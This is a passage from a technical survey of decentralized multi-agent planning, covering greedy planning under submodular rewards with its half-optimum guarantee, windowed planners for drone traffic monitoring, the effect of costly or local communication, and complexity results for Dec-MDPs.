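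For teams that meet the condition, converging to an equilibrium is as good as converging to the optimum, apart from a small loss due to the minimum share δ. An optimal joint policy is always an equilibrium, so if there is only one equilibrium, it must be optimal.

Teams with several equilibria belong to the wider class of potential games, in which every player's gain from a change of policy equals the change in one common function. For a team, that function is the shared reward. The same work cites a 2026 result by Jordan and Kamgarpour that players in potential games with independent processes can learn an approximate equilibrium without communicating, even if they only partly observe their own states. The number of samples and the computing time required grow slightly faster than a polynomial. The equilibrium a team learns may again be far from its optimum.

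## Greedy planning when rewards have diminishing returns

Repeated best response can end arbitrarily far from the optimum when agents need one another to earn a reward. When agents mainly duplicate each other's work, like two drones filming the same street, a planner can choose policies one agent at a time, in a single pass through the team, and still guarantee at least half of the best possible value.

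### Submodular rewards

In the surveillance example, the drones earn the team one point for every distinct car in view. Drone 1 sees cars a, b and c, and drone 2 sees c and d. On its own, drone 2 earns 2 points. With drone 1 in place, drone 2 adds only 1 point, because drone 1 already sees car c.

To state this in general, let f assign a reward to every set of contributions, where a contribution is one agent's current local state and action. The reward is *monotone* if further contributions never lower it, so that f(A) ≤ f(B) whenever A ⊆ B. It is *submodular* if a contribution x adds at least as much to a small set as to a larger one that contains it:

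f(A ∪ {x}) − f(A) ≥ f(B ∪ {x}) − f(B), for A ⊆ B and x not in B

Each side of the inequality is a *marginal gain* of x. In the model of Chen and colleagues, agents have independent transitions and a mission has H steps. At each step, the team's reward is f applied to its agents' current contributions.

Shieh and colleagues (2014) used such a reward, together with greedy planning, to coordinate teams of guards. Kumar, Varakantham and Kumar (2017), in *Decentralized Planning in Stochastic Environments with Submodular Rewards*, then studied transition-independent Dec-MDPs with submodular rewards in general. In the patrol example, a guard may overlook an intruder. If k guards patrol a target worth y, the team earns y · (1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ), where ε is the effectiveness of one guard. With ε = 0.6, the first guard secures 60% of the value, the second adds 24% and the third 9.6%. Because the reward depends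 on the number of guards, two guards at the same target must be different elements of the set. Chen and colleagues' formula merges identical state-action pairs, so a modeller who wants the second guard to count would have to include each agent's identity in its local state.

### Planning for one agent at a time

The greedy planner takes the agents in a fixed order. For agent i it does the following:

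1. Keep the policies already chosen for agents 1 to i − 1.
2. For every step, local state s and action a of agent i, find the expected marginal gain of (s, a), given what the earlier agents will probably be doing at that step.
3. Solve agent i's own MDP with these gains as its rewards, and fix the resulting policy.

The agents plan one at a time, and none of them replans. Agent 1 plans as if it were alone, and later agents avoid work that the earlier ones will probably do. Each agent is credited only with what it adds to the earlier agents' gains, so the values of the n separate MDPs add up to the team's value.

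Calculating the gains exactly can require summing over all joint states of the earlier agents. Chen and colleagues instead simulate the earlier agents' missions and average the results. With n agents, S local states, A actions and H steps, ln(2nSAH/δ) / (2ε²) simulated missions are enough to keep every estimate within ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. For ten agents, 100 states, five actions, 20 steps and ε = δ = 0.01, this is about 84,000 missions.

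The drone example does not need simulation because the drones' positions are independent. If drone 1 sees a certain car with probability 0.5 and drone 2 sees it with probability 0.4, both miss it with probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Drone 3 therefore adds an expected 0.3 points if it sees the car.

### Why the result is at least half the optimum

Let V be the value of the greedy plan and V\* the value of the best joint policy. The proof uses a thought experiment in which one team follows the greedy plan and another follows the best joint policy, both on the same map at the same time, with each team moving independently of the other.

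1. The combined team of 2n agents earns at least V\*, because the reward is monotone.
2. Start with the greedy team and add the optimal agents one by one. Their gains must therefore add up to at least V\* − V.
3. By submodularity, optimal agent i adds no more to this crowd than it would add to greedy agents 1 to i − 1 alone.
4. Greedy agent i has the policy that adds the most to agents 1 to i − 1, so its gain Vᵢ is at least as large.
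5. Therefore V\* − V ≤ V₁ + … + Vₙ = V, which gives V ≥ V\*/2.

Using estimated gains reduces the guarantee to V\*/2 − εnH. In the example with 84,000 simulated missions, the extra loss could be as large as 0.01 × 10 × 20 = 2, while a team can earn at most 20 because f lies between 0 and 1.

V\* is the value of the best joint policy when every agent sees the states of all the others, whereas the greedy policies use only local states. Step 4 can validly compare an agent that can react to its teammates with one that cannot only because transitions are independent. Whatever information agent i uses to pick its actions, its next state depends only on its own state and action. Its occupancy measure therefore satisfies agent i's flow equations, so some local policy has the same occupancy measure.

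For example, suppose an optimal joint policy sends rover 1 to a site exactly when rover 2 has had a fast drive, which happens half the time. A local policy in which rover 1 tosses a coin visits the site equally often. Rover 1's visits then no longer depend on rover 2's drive, but this doesn't affect step 4, which measures the gain from adding rover 1 to the greedy agents, whose movements are independent of that drive. If agents could affect each other's transitions, an optimal teammate might open a gate for rover 1, and no local policy could reproduce the result.

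Chen and colleagues construct this local policy by summing the joint policy's action probabilities over the other agents' states, without weighting those states by how likely they are, so the sums can exceed 1. Zolfimoselo, Geroliminis and Kamgarpour correct this in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Trajectory Rewards*. Their policy takes action a in state s with the probability that the optimal agent is in s and takes a, divided by the probability that it is in s.

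Communication during the mission can therefore at most double such a team's reward, since the best local policies yield at least as much reward as the greedy ones.

Kumar and colleagues proved the 50% guarantee in 2017, before Chen and colleagues described their own framework as the first for this setting. They showed that the team's expected value is itself a monotone submodular function of the set of chosen policies, then applied a classical 1978 result on greedy selection. Their proof compares the greedy solution with the best set of local policies, and Chen and colleagues' newer proof extends the comparison to fully informed teams.

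The guarantee is better if all agents are interchangeable, with the same start state, transitions and effect on the reward. Each greedy agent could then use the policy of any of the n agents in an optimal plan, so it closes at least 1/n of the remaining gap to V\*. The team therefore earns at least 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ of the optimum, which is 75% for two agents and stays above 63% for any number.

### An example close to the worst case

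Suppose agent 1 can watch either a shared spot worth 3 or a private spot worth 2.9, and agent 2 can watch only the shared spot. If agent 1 plans first, it takes the shared spot. Agent 2 then adds nothing, and the team earns 3. The optimal plan puts agent 1 at the private spot and earns 5.9, so the greedy plan achieves 51% of the optimum. If agent 2 plans first, greedy planning finds the optimal plan.

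Kumar and colleagues' version chooses the order during planning. In each round, every remaining agent computes its best policy, and the planner fixes the policy with the largest gain. The same problem can still occur. If agent 2 has a slightly worse camera and earns only 2.95 at the shared spot, the planner fixes agent 1's policy first and the team again earns 3, while the optimum is 5.85.

Choosing the order also requires solving more MDPs, up to 465 for 30 agents instead of 30. A *lazy* version avoids solving many of them. An agent's gain can only shrink as the team grows, so its gain from an earlier round is an upper bound on its current gain. Suppose three agents start with gains of 10, 8 and 3. The planner fixes the first agent and recomputes the second, whose gain falls to 6. Since 6 is more than 3, the planner can fix the second agent without recomputing the third.

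Kumar and colleagues also give a bound that a planner can compute afterwards for any joint policy π:

V(π\*) ≤ V(π) + Σᵢ δᵢ(π)

Here π\* is the best joint policy and δᵢ(π) is the most that a second copy of agent i could add to the team. When both agents watch the shared spot, a copy of agent 1 could add 2.9 and a copy of agent 2 could add nothing, so the bound is 3 + 2.9 = 5.9. When agent 1 watches the private spot, neither copy could add anything, which proves the plan optimal. On two benchmark problems, these bounds showed that some plans were worth close to 90% of the optimum.

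In this example, one round of repeated best response would also move agent 1 to the private spot. More generally, when the reward is monotone and submodular, any joint policy that no agent can improve alone is worth at least half the optimum. This is because adding agent i's optimal policy to the whole team would gain no more than agent i's current policy already adds to its teammates, and these current contributions sum to at most V, the value of the current joint policy. Kumar and colleagues similarly prove that when agents have separate rewards and each receives at least its marginal contribution, every Nash equilibrium gives at least half of the best total.

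In *Decentralized Planning for Non-Dedicated Agent Teams with Submodular Rewards in Uncertain Environments*, Agrawal, Varakantham and Yeoh apply greedy planning to teams whose members may be called away, such as police officers who leave a patrol to attend an accident. When an agent leaves, the remaining agents replan for the rest of the mission. The 50% guarantee holds for each new planning problem but not for the mission as a whole, because the first plan did not account for the departure.

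### Why one step is already hard

Finding the optimum is NP-hard even for a one-step mission in which every agent's state is known. Suppose n drones can each choose from the same list of camera positions, and each position covers certain cars. Deciding whether the drones can cover all the cars is the set cover problem, which is NP-complete. Chen and colleagues show that the one-step problem is equivalent to maximising a monotone submodular function with one choice per agent.

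The drones' problem is hard because the number of combinations of positions grows exponentially with the number of drones, and even a central controller that sees everything would face this difficulty. Two drones could simply try every pair of positions, because they have no private information. The team decision problem is hard even for two agents because each has private information. More elaborate algorithms for the one-step problem guarantee 1 − 1/e of the optimum, about 63%, but they evaluate the reward many more times.

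### Learning the transitions

When the transition probabilities are unknown, Chen and colleagues let the team learn them over T missions. Before each mission, the planner estimates the probabilities from past transitions and runs the greedy method on the estimates. It adds a bonus to the value of state-action pairs that an agent has rarely tried and gives untried pairs the highest possible value, H, so that the agents explore until the estimates are good enough.

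The benchmark is half the optimum, since that is what greedy planning guarantees with known transitions. *Half-regret* is the sum of V\*/2 − Vₖ over all missions, where Vₖ is the value of the plan for mission k. With high probability it is at most of order

S²AH³n² · log T + H²nS · √(AT)

ignoring further logarithmic factors. The average per mission therefore shrinks like 1/√T. The bound is polynomial in the number of agents because the agents' transitions are independent. The proof replaces one agent's true probabilities with estimates at a time, and the n errors add up.

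The bound is still far from practical. For five agents with 20 states, four actions and ten steps, the second term averages 20,000/√T per mission, ignoring constants and logarithms. This falls below 1 point, out of a possible 10, only after 400 million missions. The proof also sets the simulation error to about 1/T, so the number of simulated missions before each real one grows with T².

### Returns that also diminish over time

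In Chen and colleagues' model, a drone can earn a point for the same car at every step. In many tasks, however, a second look soon after the first is worth less, whichever drone takes it. Zolfimoselo and colleagues therefore define a monotone submodular reward F over all the team's visits during the mission, where a visit is a pair (t, s) of time and local state.

With diminishing returns, an agent's history matters again. Suppose wind may have blown a drone to a crossing from either the left or the right. The drone should avoid the road it has just watched, but its current position does not reveal which one that was. The example depends on randomness, because *Submodular Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that a single agent with a fixed start and deterministic moves can do as well using only its current state and the time as it can using its full history.

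Under standard complexity assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a fixed fraction of the optimum, even for one agent with deterministic moves. Without further assumptions, the best earlier guarantee for one agent was a fraction of order 1/H. *Strong and Compact Policies for Submodular Markov Decision Processes* (2026) improves this to order 1/log H.

A constant guarantee needs a limit on how much earlier visits can reduce the value of later ones. For one agent, researchers guarantee 1 − c of the optimum, where the *total curvature* c is the largest fraction by which other visits can reduce the gain from a visit. This guarantee is often useless for teams. If four drones already watch every road around a crossing, a fifth adds nothing, so c = 1 and the guarantee is zero.

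Zolfimoselo and colleagues count only the effect of old visits. Their *pre-window curvature* is

cₘ = 1 − min Δ(x | B ∪ Z) / Δ(x | Z)

Δ(x | Z) is the marginal gain of a visit x when the team already has the visits in Z. B contains only visits made more than m steps before x, while Z can contain any visits. The minimum is over all cases where Δ(x | Z) is positive. Thus cₘ is the largest fraction by which visits made more than m steps earlier can reduce the gain from a current one. It never increases as m grows, and it is zero if the reward is a sum of separate rewards for each step, however much the agents overlap.

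### Traffic monitoring

In the main example, drones fly over a grid of roads and monitor the roads next to their current crossing. A road that no drone has monitored is worth w. Monitoring reduces its value to zero, and after ℓ steps it has recovered to w · (1 − e^(−βℓ)), where β is the recovery rate.

The most recent visit outside the window took place m + 1 steps ago. If it was the only earlier visit, the road is now worth w · (1 − e^(−β(m+1))) instead of w, a reduction by the fraction e^(−β(m+1)). Zolfimoselo and colleagues prove that no other case is worse, so

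cₘ = e^(−β(m+1)), for m < H

The result depends on how the value recovers. Suppose it instead rises by 0.1 per step, and a drone monitors a road at steps 0 and 5. An extra visit at step 4 earns 0.4 but reduces the reward at step 5 from 0.5 to 0.1, so it adds nothing. Without the visit at step 0, the extra visit would add 0.1. The visit at step 0 therefore removes the whole gain, so cₘ = 1 for m = 3.

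### The windowed greedy planner

The windowed planner also plans for one agent at a time, but each planning state includes the agent's last m local states as well as its current one. The reward for a visit is its expected marginal gain, given the agent's own visits in this window and the complete trajectories of the agents that have already planned. The planner estimates this gain from simulated trajectories and then solves the enlarged MDP.

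If the planner discarded every agent's old visits, adding an agent could lower its objective. Suppose monitoring a road earns 1 at first, 1/4 one step after the last visit and 7/16 two steps after. Agent 1 monitors it at steps 0 and 2. With m = 1, the planner has discarded the first visit by step 2, so its objective is 1 + 1 = 2. If agent 2 monitors the road at step 1, the objective falls to 1 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1.5, although the true reward rises from 1.4375 to 1.5. The proof of the 50% guarantee needs an objective that never falls when agents join, so the planner keeps the earlier agents' full trajectories.

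The remaining error comes from the agent's own forgotten visits. Let G be the sum of the gains that the agents expect when they plan, and J the true value of the plan. Forgetting can only make gains look larger, and by at most the factor that cₘ allows, so (1 − cₘ) · G ≤ J ≤ G. The argument with two teams on one map now gives J\* ≤ J + G, where J\* is the best value for agents who see everybody's full history. Since G ≤ J / (1 − cₘ),

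J ≥ (1 − cₘ) / (2 − cₘ) · J\*

apart from an error for the simulated estimates. If cₘ = 0, this is the 50% guarantee again. For traffic monitoring with β = 0.5 and m = 3, cₘ = e⁻² ≈ 0.14, and the guarantee is 0.86 / 1.86 ≈ 0.46. Slower recovery requires a longer memory:

| Steps remembered, m | cₘ for β = 0.5 | Guarantee | cₘ for β = 0.1 | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
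| 1 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.82 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.31 |

The number of enlarged states can grow as Sᵐ⁺¹, which is 25.6 billion for a grid with 400 crossings and m = 3. But a drone can only hover or move to one of four neighbouring crossings, so at most 400 × 5³ = 50,000 of these states can occur.

If roads never recover (β = 0), only the first visit counts, and cₘ is 1 for every window shorter than the mission. The Mars rovers' redundant sites are similar, since a second set of data is worth little no matter when it is collected. But the planner doesn't need a window for these sites, because a rover's local state records what it has collected. The planner can therefore calculate each marginal gain exactly, so the 50% guarantee applies.

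### Experiments

The March 2026 version of Chen and colleagues' paper contains no experiments, but Zolfimoselo and colleagues tested its planner alongside their own. They used a 20 × 20 grid, missions of 20 steps, random starting positions and deterministic moves. With 20 drones, remembering up to three steps gave better results than Chen and colleagues' planner, with the largest improvement when roads recovered slowly. When roads recovered fully after one step, the two planners performed about equally well.

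The other baseline was the learning method from *Submodular Reinforcement Learning*, which trains a neural network to control the drones. Zolfimoselo and colleagues tried networks with and without memory, and the table gives the better result of the two. Values are the total reward divided by the combined full value of all roads, with β = 0.4 and m = 3:

| Drones | Windowed greedy | Neural network, same computing time | Neural network, 20 times the computing time |
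|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.248 | 0.255 | 0.258 |
| 6 | 0.669 | 0.675 | 0.710 |
| 10 | 1.031 | 1.025 | 1.084 |
| 20 | 1.808 | 1.632 | 1.826 |
| 30 | 2.445 | 2.178 | 2.321 |

The neural networks received all the drones' positions, whereas each greedy policy used only its own drone's recent positions. The networks also trained on a GPU, while the greedy planner ran on one CPU core. Despite these advantages, the networks were at most 6% better, and with 30 drones they were still 5% worse after 20 times the computing time.

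The theoretical guarantee for these runs is much weaker than the results suggest. With 20 drones and about 170 simulated trajectories per estimate, the theorem guarantees a value of only about 0.44(J\* − 3.0), where the 3.0 subtracted is larger than the 1.8 the plan earned. Using about 173,000 trajectories per estimate reduces the subtracted amount to 0.1, but it barely changed the plan's value.

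### Complementary rewards

None of these guarantees covers tasks in which agents earn more together than the sum of what each earns alone. In the two-rover example, a joint visit to the shared site earns an extra 8. Rover 1 plans first, before Rover 2 has a policy, and chooses "always private" for a value of 5. Rover 2 then does the same because it would have no partner at the shared site. The greedy plan is worth 10 and the optimum is 12. As with repeated best response, a larger joint reward would raise the optimum but leave the greedy plan at 10.

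The proof fails at step 3, because an optimal agent may now add more to a large team than to a small one. For the same reason, the guarantees do not cover sensor networks in which two sensors must scan a target together.

A weaker guarantee holds if complementary rewards are only a small part of the mission. If they can add at most C in total, and the rest of the reward is monotone and submodular, a greedy planner that ignores them earns at least (V\* − C)/2. For the two rovers, C = 8, so the planner is guaranteed only 2.

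## What changes when agents can share their states

The methods so far plan for agents that hear nothing from one another during the mission. A radio or a camera changes what each agent knows when it acts, and this changes the planning problem:

| Sharing during the mission | What an agent knows when it acts | Optimal planning |
|---|---|---|
| None | Its own local state | NP-complete |
| At a cost per exchange | Its own local state and everyone's state at the last exchange | NP-complete |
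| Free | Everyone's current state | Polynomial in the number of joint states |
| Within a distance | The states of nearby agents | Near-optimal policies exist if agents see far enough |

In the two-rover example, the optimum rises from 12 to 12.5 if the rovers learn each other's drive speed before choosing a site. This is because they can then each choose a private site when both drives were slow, and both go to the shared site otherwise.

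Communication raises the optimum only if each rover learns the other's speed. If rover 1 reports its speed but hears nothing back, the optimum remains 12. When rover 1 has driven slowly, sending both rovers to the shared site is worth 10 on average, and so is keeping both at their private sites, so rover 2 has no reason to change its plan after hearing the report.

When rewards have diminishing returns, sharing states can at most double what the team earns, but there is no such limit in general. Suppose two agents each see a random number from 1 to 100, and the team earns a reward of 1 only if each agent names the other's number. They always succeed if they share, but at most 1% of the time if they don't.

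### Free sharing: one MDP for the whole team

If the agents share their states at every step for free, they all know the joint state. The team can then act as one decision-maker that chooses joint actions. This model is called a *multi-agent MDP*, and its optimal value satisfies

V\*(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [R(s, a, s′) + V\*(s′)], with the sum over next joint states s′

A planner can solve this equation backwards from the last step, in time polynomial in the number of joint states. Two rovers with 50 local states each have 2,500 joint states, so their problem is easy to solve. Ten such rovers have about 10¹⁷ joint states, and if each rover has two actions, the planner must compare 1,024 joint actions in each state.

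Independent transitions help less when agents can share their states. In a networked team that cannot communicate, the value of a joint policy splits into one part for each group of agents with a common reward, but the optimal value with full information does not. Suppose rover 2 shares one site with rover 1 and another with rover 3. If rover 3 falls behind, rover 2 may go to the site it shares with rover 1 instead, so rover 1's best action depends on rover 3's state even though rovers 1 and 3 share no reward.

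*Solving Transition-Independent Multi-agent MDPs with Sparse Interactions (Extended version)* (Scharpff, Roijers and colleagues, 2015) uses the *return* of a history, which is the sum of the rewards the team received in it. The return can be split because each reward depends only on the agents involved. The value of a given policy is the average return over all its possible histories. A planner must still search through policies to find the best one, but it can store the rewards separately for each agent as it searches.

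### Conditional return graphs and CoRe

The planner first assigns every joint reward to one of the agents involved. It then builds a *conditional return graph* for each agent, with a layer for every time step and a node for every local state the agent can reach. The arcs between nodes represent the agent's possible transitions. An arc splits into several only where another agent's action or transition would change the reward, and a single branch covers all other cases.

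In the two-rover example, the planner might assign the joint reward of 8 to rover 1. After a fast drive, rover 1's graph then has three arcs:

- the private site, worth 5;
- the shared site if rover 2 also goes there, worth 12;
- the shared site if rover 2 does anything else, worth 4.

Rover 2's graph contains only its local rewards, so it needs no branches for rover 1.

With horizon h, at most S local states and A actions per agent, the size of a graph is at most of order

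h · A · S² · (αβ)ʷ

Here w is the largest number of other agents in any one reward. For any one transition of the agent, α is the largest number of another agent's actions that affect the reward, and β is the largest number of another agent's state changes that affect it. For n agents, the full space of joint transitions has order h · S²ⁿ · Aⁿ. With four agents, h = 10, S = 20, A = 4, w = 1 and α = β = 2, this is about 6.6 × 10¹³, compared with 64,000 for each graph.

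The graphs also provide bounds on the team's value. Working backwards, the planner finds the highest and lowest return each agent's graph allows from each local state. The highest returns sum to an upper bound, and the lowest sum to a lower bound. The upper bound may be higher than the team can achieve because the agents' best returns may require incompatible actions.

The search algorithm, CoRe (conditional return policy search), starts from the initial joint state and does the following:

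1. Divide the agents into groups that can still affect each other's rewards, and treat each group separately.
2. Use the graphs to bound the value of every joint action open to the group.
3. Discard any joint action whose upper bound is below another's lower bound.
4. For each remaining joint action, repeat the procedure from every joint state it may lead to, and keep the action with the highest expected value.

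In Scharpff and colleagues' worked example, one joint action is worth between 13 and 16 and another is worth exactly 12.5, so the search can drop the second.

Step 1 matters most when agents perform each task only once. After a rover has finished at its last shared site, it no longer affects the other rovers' rewards. From then on, the planner only has to solve that rover's own MDP.

Scharpff and colleagues tested CoRe on road maintenance. Each agent is a contractor with several tasks, any of which may be delayed, and the contractors pay a penalty when simultaneous roadworks obstruct traffic. The first experiment compared optimal policies with and without shared information for two contractors. On random problems, the two kinds of policy had equal value in about half the cases. On problems designed so that contractors had to react to each other's delays, the policies without sharing lost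 33% of the value on average and up to 75%.

The next tests used 1,200 problems with two to four agents, three tasks per agent and a 30-minute limit. Return graphs alone cut the number of joint actions evaluated to roughly a tenth, and the bounds reduced it further. The best earlier method used SPUDD, a general MDP solver that stores values compactly in decision diagrams. SPUDD failed on 63.9% of the problems that CoRe solved, while CoRe failed on 3.4% of those that SPUDD solved. Only the methods with return graphs solved any problems with four agents. On another set of problems with few links between agents, CoRe solved about a quarter of those with ten agents and four time steps, whereas earlier methods had not got beyond five agents.

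### Paying for each exchange

Messages may use scarce power or bandwidth, or reveal an aircraft's position, so a *Dec-POMDP with communication* adds to the usual model a set of messages Σ and a cost C for each message. The cost of sending nothing is zero. At each step, the agents act, observe and then decide whether to send a message, which arrives immediately. A local policy therefore has one part for actions and another for messages.

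Goldman and Zilberstein study mutual communication, in which both agents reveal their information whenever either starts an exchange, and the team incurs the communication cost once. They prove that if all messages cost the same, the agents never need to send anything except their latest observations. In a Dec-MDP, the two observations together determine the joint state, so the agents could learn nothing more about it from other messages, and sending less would not reduce the cost. They don't need to send promises or instructions either, because they agreed on their policies beforehand and can work out what each will do in any joint state.

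This no longer holds if some messages take fewer resources to send than others. A robot may do better to send one coordinate instead of two, or only its distance from a landmark.

Suppose each exchange between the two rovers reduces the team's reward by m. If they always exchange speeds after the drive, the team earns 12.5 − m. The team does better if rover 1 starts an exchange only after a slow drive. If rover 2 hears nothing, it can infer that rover 1 had a fast drive, so it should go to the shared site. The exchange then happens half the time, so the team earns 12.5 − 0.5m. Communication is therefore worthwhile if m is below 1.

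Between exchanges, an agent can base its decisions on its own local state, the time, and the joint state at the last exchange. Unless that joint state includes the time, the agent must also remember when the exchange took place. This makes the policy tables larger, but their size is still polynomial in the number of joint states. For two agents with 50 local states each and a horizon of ten steps, a table without communication has 500 entries, and one with communication can have almost 7 million.

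The problem remains in NP for two agents with independent transitions and observations, because a planner can still write down and check these policies efficiently. It also remains NP-hard, because the penalty for sending messages may be so high that the agents should never communicate, which leaves the original problem. General Dec-MDPs remain NEXP-complete. Communication can therefore greatly improve the team's performance, but it does not change the worst-case complexity.

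### Local plans between exchanges

Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Communication-Based Decomposition Mechanisms for Decentralized MDPs*, divide planning with costly messages into a series of separate local problems. After an exchange, both agents know the joint state, and a table called a *mechanism* assigns each of them a local plan. They follow these plans independently until one of them starts the next exchange, then look up new plans for the new joint state.

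Viewed only at the moments of exchange, the problem is a multi-agent MDP whose "actions" are pairs of local plans, which may last for several steps. A planner could solve it by the usual methods if there were few plans to choose from.

When transitions and observations are independent and the local plans are unrestricted, the decomposition loses nothing, because any joint policy already consists of such plans, one pair for each joint state and time at which an exchange can occur. But there are far too many plans to search. Goldman and Zilberstein represent them as trees that branch on everything an agent might observe. For two robots on a grid of 100 squares, they estimate that one round of the search could add 36 to the power of 100ᵀ⁻¹ nodes. Much of this branching is unnecessary because a plan needs to depend only on the local state and time, but finding the best pair is still NP-hard.

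One practical mechanism assigns each agent a local goal from a fixed list and sets a number of steps, k, after which both agents must communicate. An algorithm computes the quickest route to each goal, then searches for the best goals and k for every joint state. It runs in polynomial time, but only aims to find the best mechanism of this form. The agents cannot follow plans outside the list or decide when to communicate based on what happens to them.

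Fixing the exchange time can lower the two rovers' reward. If an exchange reduces the reward by 0.6, always communicating after the drive yields 11.9 and never communicating yields 12, so the best mechanism with fixed times never communicates. Letting rover 1 communicate only after a slow drive yields 12.2.

The mechanism needs an entry for every joint state, and the number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of agents, although Goldman and Zilberstein write that the work grows only linearly. If agents can interfere with each other, the additional loss is at most 2TΔ, where T is the horizon and Δ is the most that one agent's choice of goal can add to the other's costs.

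The results were mixed in a test with two machines, one making boxes and the other the cereal to go in them. When each machine succeeded 20% of the time and an exchange carried a penalty of 1, the method scored −19.6, compared with −27.0 for communicating at every step. When each succeeded 80% of the time and an exchange carried a penalty of 10, it scored −81.8, compared with −111.0. In the second case, however, the method had evidently not found the best mechanism. Each machine lost only 1 per step for ten steps, so a plan without any communication would have scored at least −20.

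A simpler version takes the local plans as given and chooses only when to communicate. It finds the best time for a single exchange, assuming no others will follow, and recalculates after each exchange. Goldman and Zilberstein tested it on two robots trying to meet on a 10 × 10 grid, with the midpoint between them as the goal. If moves succeed with probability 0.4 and the robots are five squares apart, they should communicate after four steps when the penalty for an exchange is 1, and after nine when it is 10.

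When moves succeeded 20% of the time and each exchange carried a penalty of 1, the robots communicated 6.7 times on average, compared with 31 times without a penalty. They scored −63.8, against −62.9 without a penalty. These scores seem to leave out the penalties themselves, since otherwise the robots would have met sooner despite communicating less. The published score without communication, −104.9, can't be compared with these because it is for robots that start 18 squares apart. Even if they could communicate without a penalty, those robots would need at least 45 steps on average, for a score of −90 at best.

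### Seeing only nearby agents

Drones and delivery robots may be able to see others only within a certain range. DeWeese and Qu (2024), in *Locally Interdependent Multi-Agent MDP*, introduced a model for teams whose members also affect each other's rewards only when they are close. Each agent has a position and possibly an internal state, such as the job it is doing. The model has three main conditions:

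- Two agents can share a reward or penalty only within a distance d.
- An agent can move at most one unit per step, and its transitions are independent of the others'.
- Agents can see and talk to each other within a distance v, which is greater than d.

Agents can also pass on information, so if A sees B and B sees C, all three form a group and choose their actions together. The model can represent robots that must avoid collisions or fly in formation. It can also represent a fixed obstacle as an agent that cannot act.

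Ignoring agents outside the group loses only a limited amount of value because they cannot affect its rewards immediately. They are more than v away, and two agents can close the gap by at most two units per step, so they need about (v − d)/2 steps to come within distance d. With a discount factor γ below 1, rewards that far in the future count for less.

DeWeese and Qu (2025), in *Thinking Beyond Visibility*, use this to prove a guarantee for a large class of policies. Let c be (v − d)/2, rounded down, and scale the rewards so that the team's total for a step is between −1 and 1. The difference between the policy's value and the optimum with full information is then

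V\*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ β · γᶜ⁻¹ / (1 − γ)

where β depends mainly on γ. The bound shrinks exponentially as v increases, and every two additional units of visibility multiply the main factor by γ. A lower bound in the 2024 paper shows that no method can do better than this in general, except for constant factors.

The constant is large, however. For γ = 0.9, β can be about 92, while the value of any policy lies between −10 and 10. The guarantee is uninformative until v exceeds d by 76 units, and v must exceed d by 132 to guarantee a loss below 1.

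To compute these policies, the planner solves a simplified problem in which agents that lose sight of each other never meet again. It can then treat the parts of a split group separately, so it needs values only for groups of nearby agents. For three agents on a 100 × 100 grid with v = 2, there are 10¹² joint states but at most about 200 million group states. The number of group states still grows exponentially with the size of the largest group.

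The planner can also solve this problem as if the agents could see farther than they really can. During the mission, each group guesses where the agents outside its view are and takes the first action of the plan for that situation. The guarantee holds for any guess that fits what the group can see.

The simplest assumption is that there are no agents beyond those in view, but this can trap an agent in a loop. In one simulation, the leftmost square of a corridor gives a reward of 200 and the rightmost gives 50, and two agents on the same square incur a penalty of 500. One agent already occupies the left square. The second moves towards that square, detects the first agent and turns back. As soon as the first agent is out of view, the second assumes the square is empty and turns left again. DeWeese and Qu call this *penalty jittering*.

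Agents with memory avoid the problem by predicting the movements of those they have seen before. If everything is deterministic and all agents start within view, this policy approaches the optimum with full information as the planner's visibility and horizon increase. DeWeese and Qu ran 11 simulations, including these four:

| Simulation | Full information | With memory | Best without memory |
|---|---|---|---|
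| Two agents separate to collect rewards and then rejoin | 464.4 | 464.4 | 400.0 |
| Two agents head for one target but must stay over 20 squares apart | 8.9 | −202.0 | −1,088.0 |
| The best square in a corridor is taken | 2,405.0 | 2,328.1 | 2,000.0 |
| An agent tries to match a partner's random choice | 160.1 | 81.5 | 93.2 |

In the last case, using memory gave a worse result. The partner had two choices and made one with probability 0.51, but the policy treated that choice as certain and gave up a safe reward to match it. Using memory also gave worse results in two simulations where an agent outside the initial view made the policy's predictions wrong.

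The largest simulation had 100 agents moving between rooms for 1,000 steps, with a penalty for coming too close to one another. The planner computed coordinated actions for groups of up to three and used a partly random rule for larger ones. The agents reached 7,705 exits without a collision, and groups of four or more made up 0.9% of all groups.

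## When agents can affect each other's states or see their own only partly

Planning is NP-complete instead of NEXP-complete when agents cannot affect each other's states and each agent fully sees its own. Many teams don't quite meet these conditions. For example, one rover may have to clear a track before another can use it, or a robot's position sensor may be unreliable.

### Separate rewards do not help

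Allen and Zilberstein reverse the usual assumptions by making the team's reward the sum of the agents' local rewards while letting agents affect each other's transitions and observations. Planning for such teams is again NEXP-complete. *Agent Interactions in Decentralized Environments* (Allen, 2009) gives the full proofs for this class and the two below.

The proof modifies Bernstein and colleagues' tiling construction, in which the team is penalised if the agents name incompatible tiles. That penalty depends on both agents' actions, so it is not a local reward. It can be made local by recording one agent's actions in the other agent's state, and a simple way to do this is to add a flag to agent 1's local state. Whenever the original process would penalise the team, the new one raises the flag, and agent 1 receives −1 at the next step. This reward depends only on agent 1's state, but that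 state now depends on what agent 2 did.

The flag also gives agent 1 extra information, but this does not make the problem easier. All rewards in the construction are zero or negative, and the question is whether some joint policy earns exactly 0. Such a policy never raises the flag, so an agent that follows it learns nothing from seeing the flag down. A joint policy that earns 0 therefore still exists exactly when there is a correct tiling.

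Dependent transitions can thus substitute for a shared reward, but not the reverse. A shared reward gives agents no information during the mission because they do not observe it. If an agent's state depends on its partner's actions, its history contains evidence about the partner, and a good policy may have to use that evidence. The policy table may then be too long to serve as a certificate, which is why dependent transitions, rather than the shared reward, cause the worst difficulty.

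### When one agent's work enables another's

Becker, Lesser and Zilberstein (2004), in *Decentralized Markov Decision Processes with Event-Driven Interactions*, studied teams whose members affect each other's transitions in only a few ways. Each agent sees its own local state and has its own reward. The interactions form a list of *dependencies*, each written as a pair ⟨Eᵢ, Dⱼ⟩:

- Eᵢ is a proper event of agent i, such as clearing a track.
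- Dⱼ is a set of state-action pairs of agent j whose outcome depends on whether Eᵢ has happened.

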